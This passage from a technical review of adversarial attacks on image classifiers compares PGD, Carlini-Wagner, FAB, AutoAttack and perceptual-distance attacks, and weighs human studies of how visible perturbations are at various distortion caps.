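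PGD sometimes outperforms FAB. On a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, robust accuracy averaged over five L2 caps was 31.75% under PGD and 33.24% under FAB, each with ten starts. But PGD needs a separate run for each cap, which increases its total running time. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures and five caps, PGD with 100 starts took 31,900 seconds, FAB with 100 starts took 12,093 and Carlini-Wagner took 3,691.

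### AttackBench and the effect of software

Cinà and colleagues built AttackBench to compare many more attacks on equal terms. They tested 102 implementations in 815 experiments and gave every capped attack the search over epsilon described above.

Their score comes from areas under robustness curves. Let A be the area under the curve that an attack produces, and A* the area under the curve made from the smallest distance that any attack found for each picture. A₀ is the area if an attack never succeeded. All three areas stop at the distortion where the combined attacks have fooled the network on every picture. The score is:

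(A₀ − A) / (A₀ − A*)

Suppose a network is 90% accurate before the attack and the combined attacks reduce this to zero at 10 grey levels. Then A₀ is 9. If A* is 3 and the attack's own area is 4, the score is 5/6, or about 83 out of 100. Unlike a mean over successes, this score drops for every picture on which the attack fails.

The results give little support to a general ranking of Carlini-Wagner and PGD. This table shows the lowest and highest L2 scores among the software libraries that offer each attack, for five CIFAR-10 networks:

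| Network | Carlini-Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 65.3 to 96.0 | 51.4 to 96.1 |
| Certified defence | 44.0 to 60.3 | 19.5 to 68.9 |
| Adversarial training aimed at unseen attacks | 44.8 to 95.2 | 45.2 to 87.3 |
| Defence that obscures the gradient | 58.0 to 79.0 | 66.6 to 80.3 |
| Adversarial training with extra data | 68.8 to 95.5 | 29.4 to 94.9 |

On the undefended network, the best versions of the two attacks differ by 0.1 points, while the choice of library changes the score by 31 points for one attack and 45 for the other. A comparison that uses whichever library is convenient for each attack could therefore show a large advantage for either. Carlini-Wagner leads clearly on one network and PGD on another.

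Some of the differences have mundane causes. One library gave Auto-PGD five random starts by default while two other versions used one, so that version used up its passes on restarts before it had tried smaller caps. Some versions of Carlini-Wagner and one other attack computed two gradients separately when one backward pass would have been enough. Cinà and colleagues also note that many implementations return the last picture of a run even when an earlier one was better. AttackBench records the best picture, so its scores can be better than the results a user would get from the same implementation.

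With the search over epsilon, capped attacks are very good at finding small changes. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD matched DDN's L2 score of 92.9, and two versions of Auto-PGD had the two highest L-infinity scores, 97.6 and 97.5. PGD differs from a minimum-distortion attack mainly because, without that search, it isn't set up to find a smaller perturbation.

### AutoAttack and the attack on fixed caps

Most current robustness figures nevertheless come from AutoAttack at a single distortion cap. Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020 so that researchers would not have to tune their own attacks. It runs four attacks in order, each only on the images that survived the earlier ones. The first is Auto-PGD with a cross-entropy loss. The second is Auto-PGD with a loss that divides one difference between logits by another, so that rescaling the logits does not change it. The third is FAB, and the fourth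 is Square, which changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help. Square uses no gradients, so a defence cannot stop it by hiding them.

AutoAttack includes FAB, a minimum-distortion attack, but reports only robust accuracy at the chosen epsilon, not the smallest distances. Scionis and colleagues argue that this leaves out too much. They ran AutoAttack on 30 defended networks, 20 for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet, at a range of epsilon values. Under the L2 norm, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking as epsilon varied. Under L-infinity, all ten ImageNet defences moved by at least two places.

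As a replacement, they propose groups of minimum-distortion attacks that share a fixed allowance of passes. A greedy procedure builds each group by repeatedly giving more passes to whichever attack improves the result most per added pass. The researchers built the groups on 17 of the networks and tested them on the other 13. The largest group, with 12,000 passes per picture, matched or beat AutoAttack's L2 curve on 12 of the 13 and its L-infinity curve on 10.

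They then rank the defences by the area under the whole curve, divided by the area for an imaginary network that matches whichever defence in the collection is hardest to fool on each picture. One CIFAR-10 network, trained against L1 attacks, rises from 14th place under AutoAttack at an L2 cap of 0.5 to third by area. Another, trained against three norms at once, rises from 16th to seventh. Both lose more accuracy than their rivals at small caps but keep more of it at large ones.

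### The case for one fixed epsilon

The same data also support the fixed cap well. For L-infinity on CIFAR-10, the ranking by area is almost the same as AutoAttack's ranking at 8/255. The network in third place moves up to first, two neighbours further down swap places, and the order is otherwise unchanged apart from ties. Scionis and colleagues found only one pair of defences whose L-infinity curves cross beyond the standard cap. In the setting researchers use most, the single cap therefore loses little information about which defence is stronger, though the L2 rankings are much less stable.

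AutoAttack was built to attack at a fixed distance, and at the standard L-infinity caps it was also slightly stronger. Its estimates of robust accuracy on the 13 test networks were on average 0.2 percentage points lower than those of the largest group of attacks. It makes sense that an attack that works at one distance will sometimes find an image that a search over distances misses. At the standard L2 caps, that group was stronger than AutoAttack by 1.5 points on average.

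Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting curves, but they also support precise limits, because they argue that a defence needs a claim that an experiment could prove wrong. "This network resists small changes" is too vague to refute, but enough counterexamples would refute "this network is 60% accurate under any L-infinity change of up to 8/255". They concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but argue that a network that cannot withstand even these simple perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers.

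The area under a curve also has a weakness, because it gives every unit of distortion the same weight. Scionis and colleagues extend the area to the distortion at which every image has been successfully attacked on their hypothetical best network. By then some perturbations may be large enough to change what people see, and a defence should get no credit for classifying those images as before. According to Carlini and colleagues, L-infinity noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images completely unrecognisable. A sensible compromise is to draw the curve and state the largest distortion at which its values are still meaningful. Choosing that point requires evidence from human viewers, as does choosing epsilon.

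### Sharma and Chen's attack on the Mądry network

Even a complete L-infinity curve depends on the L-infinity norm being a reasonable measure of visible change. Sharma and Chen (2017) challenged that assumption in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*. Mądry's laboratory had published its adversarially trained MNIST network and invited people to attack it. The competition's rules allowed each pixel value to change by at most 0.3, a limit that Sharma and Chen deliberately exceeded.

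They used the elastic-net attack, or EAD, which extends the Carlini-Wagner attack by adding the L1 norm to its objective:

minimise c · g(x + δ) + ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ subject to x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The constant β (beta) sets the weight of the L1 norm. This term penalizes even slight changes to a pixel, so the attack concentrates the perturbation on a few pixels. It may change those a great deal, since there is no cap on the change to any single pixel.

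Sharma and Chen generated their images using undefended networks, then tested them on Mądry's defended network. They set the confidence parameter κ high to help the images transfer. Many fooled the defended network, and the digits looked only slightly altered even though the images' average L-infinity distortion was far above 0.3. Sharma and Chen also let PGD exceed the competition's limit. When the limit was high enough for PGD's images to transfer, obvious noise covered the digits and their background. They concluded that L-infinity distortion should not be the only measure of visual distortion. They based their claims about appearance on printed examples and did not test them with viewers.

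Later measurements by Croce and Hein on the same network make the result easier to understand. An L-infinity cap of 0.3 allows an MNIST perturbation an L2 norm of up to 8.4 and an L1 norm of up to 235. Within that cap, the network stayed 87.2% accurate under the strongest attack they tried. Without the cap, FAB fooled the network with perturbations whose mean L2 norm was only 1.12, or whose mean L1 norm was 3.36 when it minimised L1 instead. Turning four pixels from black to white would give a larger L1 norm, of 4. Almost all of FAB's perturbations must exceed the L-infinity cap, although their L2 and L1 norms are far below the maximums it allows.

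The pixel thresholds in the network's first layer probably explain this. They cancel the faint changes that PGD spreads over the picture at a cap of 0.3, but they let through a large change to a single pixel.

The usual reply is that Sharma and Chen did not break the defence. Carlini and colleagues say in their guide that anyone who attacks a defence must stay within the limits claimed for it. If a paper claims robustness to L2 perturbations of up to 1.5, finding adversarial images with a small L-infinity distortion is "important and useful research" but does not refute the claim. They cite Sharma and Chen as an example of researchers who openly went outside those limits. Mądry and Dimitris Tsipras, two of the network's creators, co-wrote the guide.

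The reply is right about the defence. Mądry and colleagues had claimed robustness up to an L-infinity distance of 0.3, and an image at a distance of 0.8 doesn't contradict that. But the reply doesn't address Sharma and Chen's point about appearance. An attack can exceed the L-infinity limit and still produce the cleaner-looking digit, so ranking attacks by L-infinity distortion won't necessarily rank them by realism.

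## Studies with human viewers

Several research groups have shown people adversarial images and asked different questions about them. Some showed an image with its original and asked whether the two looked different, which tests fidelity. Others showed single images and asked whether somebody had altered them, which tests naturalness. A few asked only what the image showed, which tests label preservation. The answers for the same epsilon vary considerably between studies.

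### Spotting altered birds

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online to judge whether 224-by-224-pixel photographs of birds had been altered. Each person first saw two worked examples, each pairing an unaltered picture with an altered version. The change was 8/255 in one example and 1/255 in the other, which was included to show that the difference can be hard to see. The participants then judged 50 pictures. These were ten photographs, each shown unaltered and with changes capped at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

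Viewers almost always missed changes of one grey level (1/255). They spotted most of the altered pictures at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% of those at 8/255. Four out of five pictures in each set were altered, but the low detection rate at one grey level shows that viewers were not simply answering "altered" every time. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as successful attacks, and that robustness at small epsilons deserves more attention than it gets.

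This mainly tests naturalness, but viewers could also compare images from memory, because each saw every bird five times, once without any perturbation. Redgrave and Czajka do not name the attack used to make the survey images. Elsewhere in the paper they use PGD for training and AutoAttack for testing, both with an L-infinity cap, so the perturbations in the survey images probably used most of their budget.

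### Same or different, at one second per picture

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, tested fidelity by asking online viewers whether two pictures were the same. Viewers saw each picture for a second, with a blank screen for a quarter of a second in between. One picture was an ImageNet photograph and the other an adversarial version of it, made against a network trained to resist that kind of attack. Laidlaw and colleagues report about 14,000 judgements on 2,800 pairs, but not the number of viewers. As a check, they mixed in pairs of identical pictures, and viewers called 4.1% of those different.

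The table shows the results for the two norms, with the L2 caps converted to the 0 to 1 pixel scale. The last column is the share of pictures that the network got wrong under attack:

| Norm and cap | Pairs judged different | Network wrong |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 2 grey levels | 7% | 30.4% |
| L-infinity, 4 grey levels | 11% | 44.3% |
| L-infinity, 8 grey levels | 39% | 55.7% |
| L2, 2.35 | 8% | 40.6% |
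| L2, 4.7 | 12% | 59.0% |
| L2, 9.4 | 51% | 88.5% |

At the usual ImageNet cap of 4/255, people reported a difference in only 11% of pairs, not far above the 4.1% for pairs of identical pictures. The usual L2 cap of 3.0 lies between the first two L2 rows of the table, so changes of that size should be about as visible.

The L-infinity attack with a cap of 4 grey levels and the L2 attack with a cap of 4.7 were almost equally visible, but the L2 attack fooled the network more often. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested attacks that recolour a picture, bend it slightly or alter its JPEG coefficients. Of these five ordinary kinds, the L2 attack fooled the network most often relative to how visible it was. At the middle setting, for example, viewers noticed the recolouring in 42% of pairs, but the network got only 30.8% of the pictures wrong.

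Each attack faced a different network, and the one trained against L2 attacks was weaker even on unaltered pictures, which may have helped the L2 attack. Its error rate on those pictures was 24.7%, compared with 18.3% for the network trained against L-infinity attacks. But the L2 attack keeps its lead when both attacks face the same network. Against the L2-trained network, the L-infinity attack at 4 grey levels left an accuracy of 46.1%, and the L2 attack at 4.7 left 41.0%. Against the L-infinity-trained network, the figures were 55.7% and 3.7%. This is probably because people also see the noise that an L-infinity attack adds to values that barely affect the network's answer. Some of the visual advantage credited to the Carlini-Wagner attack may therefore come from its usual norm rather than its search for the smallest change.

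### A rating study on pose estimation

Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, attacked networks that locate a person's joints in a photograph. They showed 36 people 31 pairs of pictures, with the original on the left and the altered version on the right. Viewers rated each pair 1 if they saw no difference, 2 if they saw a difference but did not find it annoying, and 3 if they found it annoying, so the study again tests fidelity. Shah and colleagues do not name the attack used to make the pairs, but they apply the result to an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method, a close relative of PGD.

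They fitted a normal distribution to the scores at each cap and used it to estimate how likely a viewer is to notice the change:

| Cap in grey levels | Mean score | Estimated chance of noticing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 | 1% |
| 2 | 1.15 | 1% |
| 4 | 1.44 | 17% |
| 8 | 1.96 | 48% |
| 16 | 2.54 | 78% |
| 32 | 2.86 | 98% |

The estimates in the last column are too low for the small caps. A mean of 1.44 on a scale of 1, 2 and 3 requires at least 22% of the ratings to be above 1, even if everyone who noticed a difference called it annoying. The problem is more obvious for the large caps, where a mean of 2.86 requires at least 86% of the ratings to be 3, but the fitted curve puts the chance of an "annoying" rating at 37%.

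The published percentages match the area under the curve above exactly 2 and 3, so each leaves out about half of the people who chose that rating. Based on the fitted means and spreads, viewers probably noticed a difference in about 39% of pairs at 4 grey levels and about two thirds at 8. The often-quoted conclusion that an 8-level change is invisible to half of viewers therefore overstates how well the attack hides its changes.

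### Why the studies disagree about 8/255

Put side by side, the three studies give very different figures:

| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | One picture at a time, after two examples | more than half | over 80% |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Two pictures in turn, one second each | 11% | 39% |
| Shah and colleagues, published | Two pictures side by side | 17% | 48% |
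| Shah and colleagues, recalculated | Two pictures side by side | about 39% | about 66% |

The highest success rates come from the study that showed pictures one at a time, without the original for comparison. Seeing the original should help people, so some other factor must outweigh its absence.

Training is a good candidate explanation, because a person who has learned the texture of the perturbations can recognize an altered image without seeing the original. The bird study began by showing all participants what an 8/255 perturbation looks like. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues (2020) remark in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* that people quickly learn to recognize the typical patterns after looking at a number of adversarial images. Those patterns depend on the network under attack, and all the altered birds each participant saw came from attacks on one network.

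How long viewers can look also affects whether they notice a change. Laidlaw and colleagues showed each of the two pictures for one second, with a blank screen between them so that viewers couldn't catch the change as a flicker. Redgrave and Czajka mention no time limit. One second may be a fair model of how somebody scrolling through pictures sees them, but it is too short to represent a moderator who suspects tampering.

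How easily people see the noise also depends on how large the picture appears, which in an online study varies with each viewer's screen and how close they sit. Noise that is obvious on an enlarged picture can vanish on a small one. All three studies used photographs much larger than those in CIFAR-10, where 8/255 is the standard cap. They therefore didn't measure how visible noise at that cap is on the small pictures researchers mostly use it for.

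The content of the pictures probably also contributes. Noise is easier to see against a smooth background than in foliage, and many bird photographs have a plain or blurred background. None of the studies varied one factor while holding the others fixed, so how much each contributes is unknown. The results suggest that nearly everybody misses changes of one or two grey levels. People who only glance at an image seem to miss changes of 4/255, while people who know what to look for notice them. Changes of 8/255 seem to be perceptible in all three studies.

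### Hiding the noise in busy regions

Göpfert and colleagues directly tested whether the location of the noise matters. They attacked 80 ImageNet photographs with an iterated version of the fast gradient sign method until the network gave a chosen wrong class a probability of 99%. The distortion cap was 1.0 on a 0 to 1 scale, which is no limit in practice, so the required confidence determined how much the picture changed.

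Their own variant of the attack measures how much the grey values vary around each pixel, then perturbs only regions where they vary a lot, such as edges and texture. An attack limited in this way makes larger changes to the pixels it perturbs and takes more steps. In one example, an attack at 43% of full strength, averaged over the picture, reached 99% certainty in 14 steps, while one at 4% needed 86.

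Thirty-five people saw pairs of pictures for five seconds each and said whether they were identical or different. They almost always recognised identical pairs. They mistook pairs for identical far more often with the localised attack than with the ordinary one. This somewhat supports Sharma and Chen's view that an attack with larger changes to single pixels can look cleaner. No Lp norm can reflect this effect, because moving the same changes to other pixels leaves every norm unchanged.

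### Do quality metrics agree with people?

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) checked fifteen existing measures of image quality, along with the L0, L2 and L-infinity pixel norms, against the opinions of 18 people. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs, cropped to 299 by 299 pixels, using six attacks at five settings each, which made 360 images. The attacks targeted an undefended Inception v3 network.

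The viewing conditions were much stricter than in the online studies. Viewers sat in a laboratory with controlled lighting, about seven picture heights from the screen, and had passed tests of eyesight and colour vision. They saw the original on the left and the altered picture on the right, and knew which was which. They rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), so this is another test of fidelity. The table shows how closely some of the measures followed the average ratings. The first column is an ordinary correlation, calculated after fitting a curve to each measure, and the second compares only the order of the images:

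| Measure | Correlation | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD, a model of visible distortion | 0.977 | 0.973 |
| PSNR | 0.962 | 0.958 |
| SSIM, which compares local structure | 0.936 | 0.939 |
| L2 | 0.914 | 0.958 |
| L0 | 0.885 | 0.915 |
| L-infinity | 0.517 | 0.645 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that the Lp norms are unsuitable for measuring how visible a perturbation is. Their data support this for L-infinity but not for L2. In the rank column, L2 ties with PSNR for second place behind MAD, ahead of thirteen other metrics designed for the purpose. They tie because PSNR is a rescaled L2 norm when all the images are the same size. Since the two order the images the same way, the lower figure for L2 in the first column must come from how well the fitted curve suits each scale.

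L-infinity probably does badly because the 360 images come from different kinds of attack. Two images can have the same largest change of 30 grey levels even though one attack changed nearly every pixel by that much and the other only a handful. Among PGD images alone, a higher cap surely makes the change more visible, as the studies with several epsilons found. L-infinity therefore works tolerably for ordering PGD images by visibility but fails when Carlini-Wagner images are included.

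High correlations were also fairly easy to get here because the researchers chose settings that produced distortions ranging from invisible to very annoying, and almost any measure of error can separate those extremes.

The SCOOTER study by Fazlija and colleagues was a harder test of the metrics. It asked 346 people to rate single pictures from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Half were unaltered ImageNet photographs, and the rest came from one of six attacks that recolour pictures or redraw them with an image generator. These attacks have no norm bound, so the results provide little direct evidence about PGD or Carlini-Wagner noise.

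All six attacks failed the naturalness test. The best, AdvPP, averaged −0.52, and the worst, a recolouring attack called NCF, averaged −1.69. Unaltered photographs averaged only +0.87 across the six experiments, so people told to look for tampering are not certain even about unaltered images.

Fazlija and colleagues then combined eight automatic measures of quality and variety into one score per attack. NCF came first, although people had rated it last, and AdvPP came second to last. The rank correlation with the human ranking is about −0.5 over the six attacks, so their description of the two rankings as almost opposite is slightly overstated. Still, the score cannot be used to choose the most natural-looking attack.

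They also compared fifteen metrics with the ratings image by image. Most of these metrics, like those in the laboratory study but unlike the combined score, compare an altered picture with its original. The best overall, a neural metric called TOPIQ, reached a rank correlation of 0.46 on one recolouring attack, but its correlation rarely exceeded 0.3 and was near zero for three attacks.

Part of this weakness comes from having too few ratings. For NCF, 1,839 images received 3,050 ratings, fewer than two each, and an average of two opinions is mostly noise. But AdvPP had about ten ratings per image, and the best metric still reached only 0.10. The task explains more of the weakness, because the metrics measure distance from an original that the viewers never saw, and a recoloured picture can be far from its original without looking wrong.

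Laidlaw and colleagues report a much better result for LPIPS, the distance computed from a neural network's internal features. Its correlation with visibility was 0.94 when they used the AlexNet network, and even with an untrained network it did better than the L2 distance. They used averages for each attack and setting, which cancel out the noise in individual judgements. SCOOTER tested fifteen metrics, including LPIPS, and found that none reliably tracked the ratings of single images. LPIPS seems to be good for comparing the average visibility of different attacks, but much less useful for predicting whether a particular picture will arouse suspicion.

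### When people see a different class

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small norm guarantees that people still see the original class. They split 399 people between three studies, one for each norm, and divided each study into three groups. The first group named the objects or digits in unaltered pictures. The second saw adversarial versions that were meant to look unchanged. The third saw versions at similar distances from the originals that were meant to mislead both people and the network. Nobody saw an original beside its altered version.

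| Norm and typical distance | Unaltered | Meant to look unchanged | Meant to mislead people |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 on MNIST, 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2 on CIFAR-10, 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity on CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The figures are the shares of answers that matched the original class. The low figure of 3% is for digits that a member of the team edited by hand in a drawing program, rather than with an algorithm, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average while checking the network's response. Digits are easy to change this way because a short stroke can turn one into another.

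The CIFAR-10 pictures did come from algorithms. For L-infinity, Sharif and colleagues used PGD, but after each step they adjusted the picture to raise its SSIM with the original for the second group, or to lower it for the third. Under the same cap, people's accuracy was 79% when SSIM was raised and 36% when it was lowered, so epsilon alone evidently does not determine whether an image keeps its class. Ordinary PGD, which ignores SSIM, would presumably produce an accuracy between the two.

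SSIM is not a reliable safeguard either. Sharif and colleagues show pictures of two different animals with an SSIM of 0.89, but adding random noise to the first picture gives an SSIM of only 0.77. Slightly shifting and rotating a picture of a horse gives 0.36, although anyone would recognise it as the same picture.

The L-infinity budget of 0.1 is about 25 grey levels, three times the standard CIFAR-10 cap, and the L2 budget of 6 is twelve times the standard 0.5. Sharif and colleagues found no published threshold for what people can see, so they chose 6 by trial. They say their results show that the norms would allow perceptible adversarial images, not that the published ones are perceptible.

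There is less evidence that images lose their class at standard caps. Tramèr and colleagues made their MNIST perturbations by hand with a cap of 0.4 rather than the usual 0.3. The most relevant figure is still Bartoldson and colleagues' rough estimate that a tenth of AutoAttack images at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 lose their class. However, CIFAR-10 pictures are so coarse that viewers in Sharif and colleagues' two studies misnamed 7% and 9% of the unaltered ones. A study measuring the loss of class at 8/255 needs to subtract such errors, ideally by showing each original picture to a separate group.

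### Carlini-Wagner and PGD before the same viewers

None of these studies compares the original Carlini-Wagner attack at its usual setting with PGD at a standard cap. Fezza and colleagues come closest, since their 18 viewers rated images from both attacks, but they publish no separate scores for each. Separate averages would mostly reflect their choice of settings, which they made to cover the whole range from invisible to annoying distortion. They ran Carlini-Wagner only with the confidence parameter κ at 10, 30 or 70, which requires far more distortion than the κ = 0 of the main published results. Their PGD epsilons run from 0.003 to 1.40 with no stated pixel scale, and a cap of 1.40 would make no sense for pixel values between 0 and 1. They released the images and ratings, so other researchers could still plot each attack's scores against distortion.

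For undefended networks, one can infer a good deal from the size of the distortions without such a study. Carlini and Wagner's mean distortion on ImageNet was less than a fifth of a grey level per value for untargeted attacks and only about 1.1 grey levels for the hardest target classes. Laidlaw and colleagues' smallest L2 cap allows about 1.5 grey levels per value on a 224 by 224 picture, and viewers saw a difference in only 8% of those pairs. The changes in Carlini-Wagner images at κ = 0 should be even harder to notice, and much harder than those in PGD images at 8/255.

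Fooling an undefended network takes much less distortion than PGD at 8/255 allows, so the visible noise at that setting comes from the researcher's choice of cap. In the bird study, AutoAttack with a cap of one grey level (1/255) cut an undefended network's accuracy from 73.7% to 0.15%, and viewers almost always missed changes of that size.

Against defended networks, even the smallest successful change can be visible. Laidlaw and colleagues' figures for the L2-trained network give a rough breakdown, assuming that all three caps were tested on the same network. The network misclassified about 25% of the pictures without any attack. Another 16% needed an L2 change of up to 2.35, 18% needed between 2.35 and 4.7, and 30% needed between 4.7 and 9.4. The remaining 11% or 12% needed more than 9.4, a size at which viewers noticed a difference about half the time.

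A minimum-distortion attack on this network would therefore visibly change some pictures, whereas PGD with a cap of 4.7 would fail on the hardest 41%. Viewers noticed distortion of 4.7 in 12% of pairs. As with average distortion, which attack's images look better depends largely on whether the hard pictures are included.

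## Experiments that replace the pixel norm with a perceptual distance

Both kinds of distortion budget work with any measure of distance, so an attack can replace the pixel norm with an estimate of how different two images look, and then minimise or cap that estimate. Researchers have built both kinds of attack around several such distances, usually to get cleaner images than PGD or Carlini-Wagner produces. Some of these experiments change both the distance and the budget rule, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement.

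### LPIPS

LPIPS compares what a neural network computes from two images. Each layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, with a list of numbers (activations) at every position. Laidlaw and colleagues scale each list to length 1, so that only its pattern counts, and divide by the square root of the number of positions, so that large layers don't dominate. They then join the values from all the layers they use into one long vector φ(x) and define the distance as:

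d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Suppose a network has a single layer with one position, whose activations are (3, 4) for the original image and (4, 3) for the altered one. Scaling each vector to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), and the distance between them is 0.28.

Most papers use a different version of LPIPS. *GreedyPixel* (2025), a paper on a black-box attack, gives the standard formula, which adds up squared differences and multiplies each layer's share by a weight fitted to human judgements. In the example, the squared difference is 0.08 before weighting. An LPIPS cap of 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments is therefore not comparable with an LPIPS score of 0.5 elsewhere.

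A pixel cap does not determine LPIPS either. *RAID* (2025), a dataset of adversarial images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, reports a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at an L-infinity cap of 8/255, with a standard deviation of 0.07. The mean rises to 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255. According to the paper, a low score does not prove that people cannot see the distortion.

### Two attacks under an LPIPS cap

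Laidlaw and colleagues designed Perceptual PGD (PPGD) and the Lagrangian Perceptual Attack (LPA), which both measure distortion with LPIPS. Both attacks maximise the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit. Their loss has no cut-off, unlike Carlini and Wagner's, so they can keep increasing this difference after the network misclassifies the image.

PPGD copies PGD, but choosing a step is harder. Under an L2 cap, the best step of a given length follows the gradient. Under LPIPS, two steps of equal length in pixel values can have very different perceptual sizes. PPGD therefore approximates φ near the current image by a linear map J and solves:

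maximise ∇loss · s subject to ‖Js‖₂ ≤ η

where s is the step and η its size in LPIPS. The solution is proportional to (JᵀJ)⁻¹∇loss. If two pixels affect the loss equally but LPIPS is ten times as sensitive to the first, PPGD moves the second pixel 100 times as far. Inverting this matrix for a real network would take too long, so the attack approximates the answer with five rounds of a standard method for linear equations, conjugate gradients.

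Projection is also harder, because no simple formula gives the nearest image within an LPIPS cap. One option is to move straight back towards the original, using bisection to find the point where the distance equals ε. The other, Newton's method, moves in the direction that reduces LPIPS fastest and usually gets within the cap in two or three steps.

LPA puts the distance into the objective instead:

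maximise gap(x + δ) − λ · max(0, d(x, x + δ) − ε)

It works as follows:

1. Start from the original image plus faint noise, with λ = 0.01.
2. Climb the gradient of the objective, in steps whose LPIPS size shrinks from ε to ε/10.
3. If the image ends up outside the cap, multiply λ by 10.
4. Run steps 2 and 3 five times in all, then project the image if it is still outside.

LPA's penalty and search over λ resemble Carlini and Wagner's method, but LPA is not a minimum-distortion attack. Its penalty is zero everywhere within the budget, so moving a successful image even closer to the original does not improve the objective. LPA and PPGD both have a fixed budget and differ only in how they enforce it.

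Laidlaw and colleagues tested both on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, against a network adversarially trained with an LPIPS budget. AlexNet supplied the distance. The table also shows how often viewers in their study judged an image different from its original:

| LPIPS cap | PPGD, network wrong | PPGD, judged different | LPA, network wrong | LPA, judged different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
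| 0.25 | 47.9% | 7% | 76.5% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 68.6% | 9% | 98.4% | 27% |
| 1 | 91.8% | 25% | 100% | 45% |

LPA is much stronger than PPGD at the same cap, but its changes are also easier to see. The difference shrinks at similar visibility, where PPGD with a cap of 1 fooled the network on 91.8% of images and LPA with a cap of 0.5 fooled it on 98.4%. An LPIPS cap evidently does not determine how visible the change is, even when both attacks compute LPIPS with the same network. LPA may use more of its budget, or it may find changes that are more visible than their AlexNet-based distance suggests.

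PPGD is the better test of the new distance because it keeps PGD's budget rule. On a network trained to resist L2 attacks, accuracy was 41.0% under AutoAttack with an L2 cap of 4.7 and 22.0% under PPGD with an LPIPS cap of 0.5. Viewers noticed changes in 12% of pairs at the L2 cap and 9% at the LPIPS cap, although the PPGD images they saw came from an attack on a different network, the one trained with an LPIPS budget. Replacing L2 with LPIPS therefore seems to have made the capped attack more effective without making the images look worse.

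The difference was larger on CIFAR-10, where a network trained with L-infinity PGD was 49.0% accurate under AutoAttack at 8/255, but only 1.6% accurate under PPGD and 0.0% under LPA, both with an LPIPS cap of 0.5. That cap looks strict, since images from ordinary pixel, recolouring and bending attacks had an average LPIPS distance of 1.13. But the viewing study did not cover CIFAR-10, so the only evidence that these images look cleaner is their LPIPS distance, which the attacks were designed to keep under the cap.

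The strength of these attacks also depends on the numerical method and on the network used to measure LPIPS. Against one perceptually trained ImageNet-100 network, PPGD left an accuracy of 45.2% with bisection and 28.7% with Newton's method, while LPA left 4.2% and 2.4%. LPA's large lead disappeared when the attacks measured LPIPS with the target network instead of AlexNet. With Newton's method, LPA then left 53.8% and PPGD left 49.7%. This is probably because an attack cannot fool a network without changing some of its activations, and those changes count towards a distance measured with the same network but may barely affect one measured with AlexNet.

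### Minimising LPIPS without a cap

Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, ran a true minimum-distortion attack with LPIPS. They replaced the distance in the Carlini-Wagner objective and set no cap. The attack fooled an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network on every image they tried, with very low distances. They also scored the images by SSIM, which equals 1 for identical images:

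| Attack | Success | LPIPS | 1 − SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity cap of 8/255 | 64% | 0.0028 | 0.018 |
| Carlini-Wagner with LPIPS | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.0004 |

(The conversion assumes that Jordan and colleagues scaled the figures for both attacks in the same way. The success rate for PGD is 100% minus the network's accuracy, so it includes images that the network got wrong without an attack.)

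The second attack has an advantage on LPIPS because it minimises the same score that Jordan and colleagues use to judge it. That doesn't directly explain its lower SSIM distance, which it did not optimise. But the minimum-distortion rule may explain much of both improvements, since PGD does not penalise distortion within its cap. The two attacks were also tested on differently trained networks. Running the ordinary L2 Carlini-Wagner attack on the second network would have shown how much LPIPS added. Jordan and colleagues instead compared their attack with a version that could also shift pixels sideways, and adding these shifts lowered LPIPS by about another third.

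### Colour differences

*Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used CIEDE2000, a formula that estimates how different two colours look. Equal steps in red, green and blue values are not equally visible, and the formula allows for this. For example, people are less sensitive to a small change in a strongly saturated colour than in a neutral grey.

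One of their attacks replaces the L2 norm in the Carlini-Wagner objective with the combined colour difference over all pixels:

minimise ‖ΔE(x, x + δ)‖₂ + c · g(x + δ)

where ΔE lists the colour difference at each pixel. Their other attack alternates between two kinds of step. While the network is right, it moves to raise the loss, and once the network is wrong, it moves to reduce the colour difference. Both are minimum-distortion attacks, and both allow larger RGB changes in places where people are less likely to see them.

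The first attack isolates the effect of the distance well because it keeps Carlini and Wagner's budget rule. However, a larger L2 norm and a smaller colour difference are to be expected, since each attack does best on the distance it minimises. Judging which images look better requires viewers or a measure that neither attack optimised. Hameed and György (2021) add in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* that Zhao and colleagues tested their method on ordinary classifiers with simple defences, which pixel-norm attacks already fool with little visible damage.

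### Perturbations as smooth as the picture

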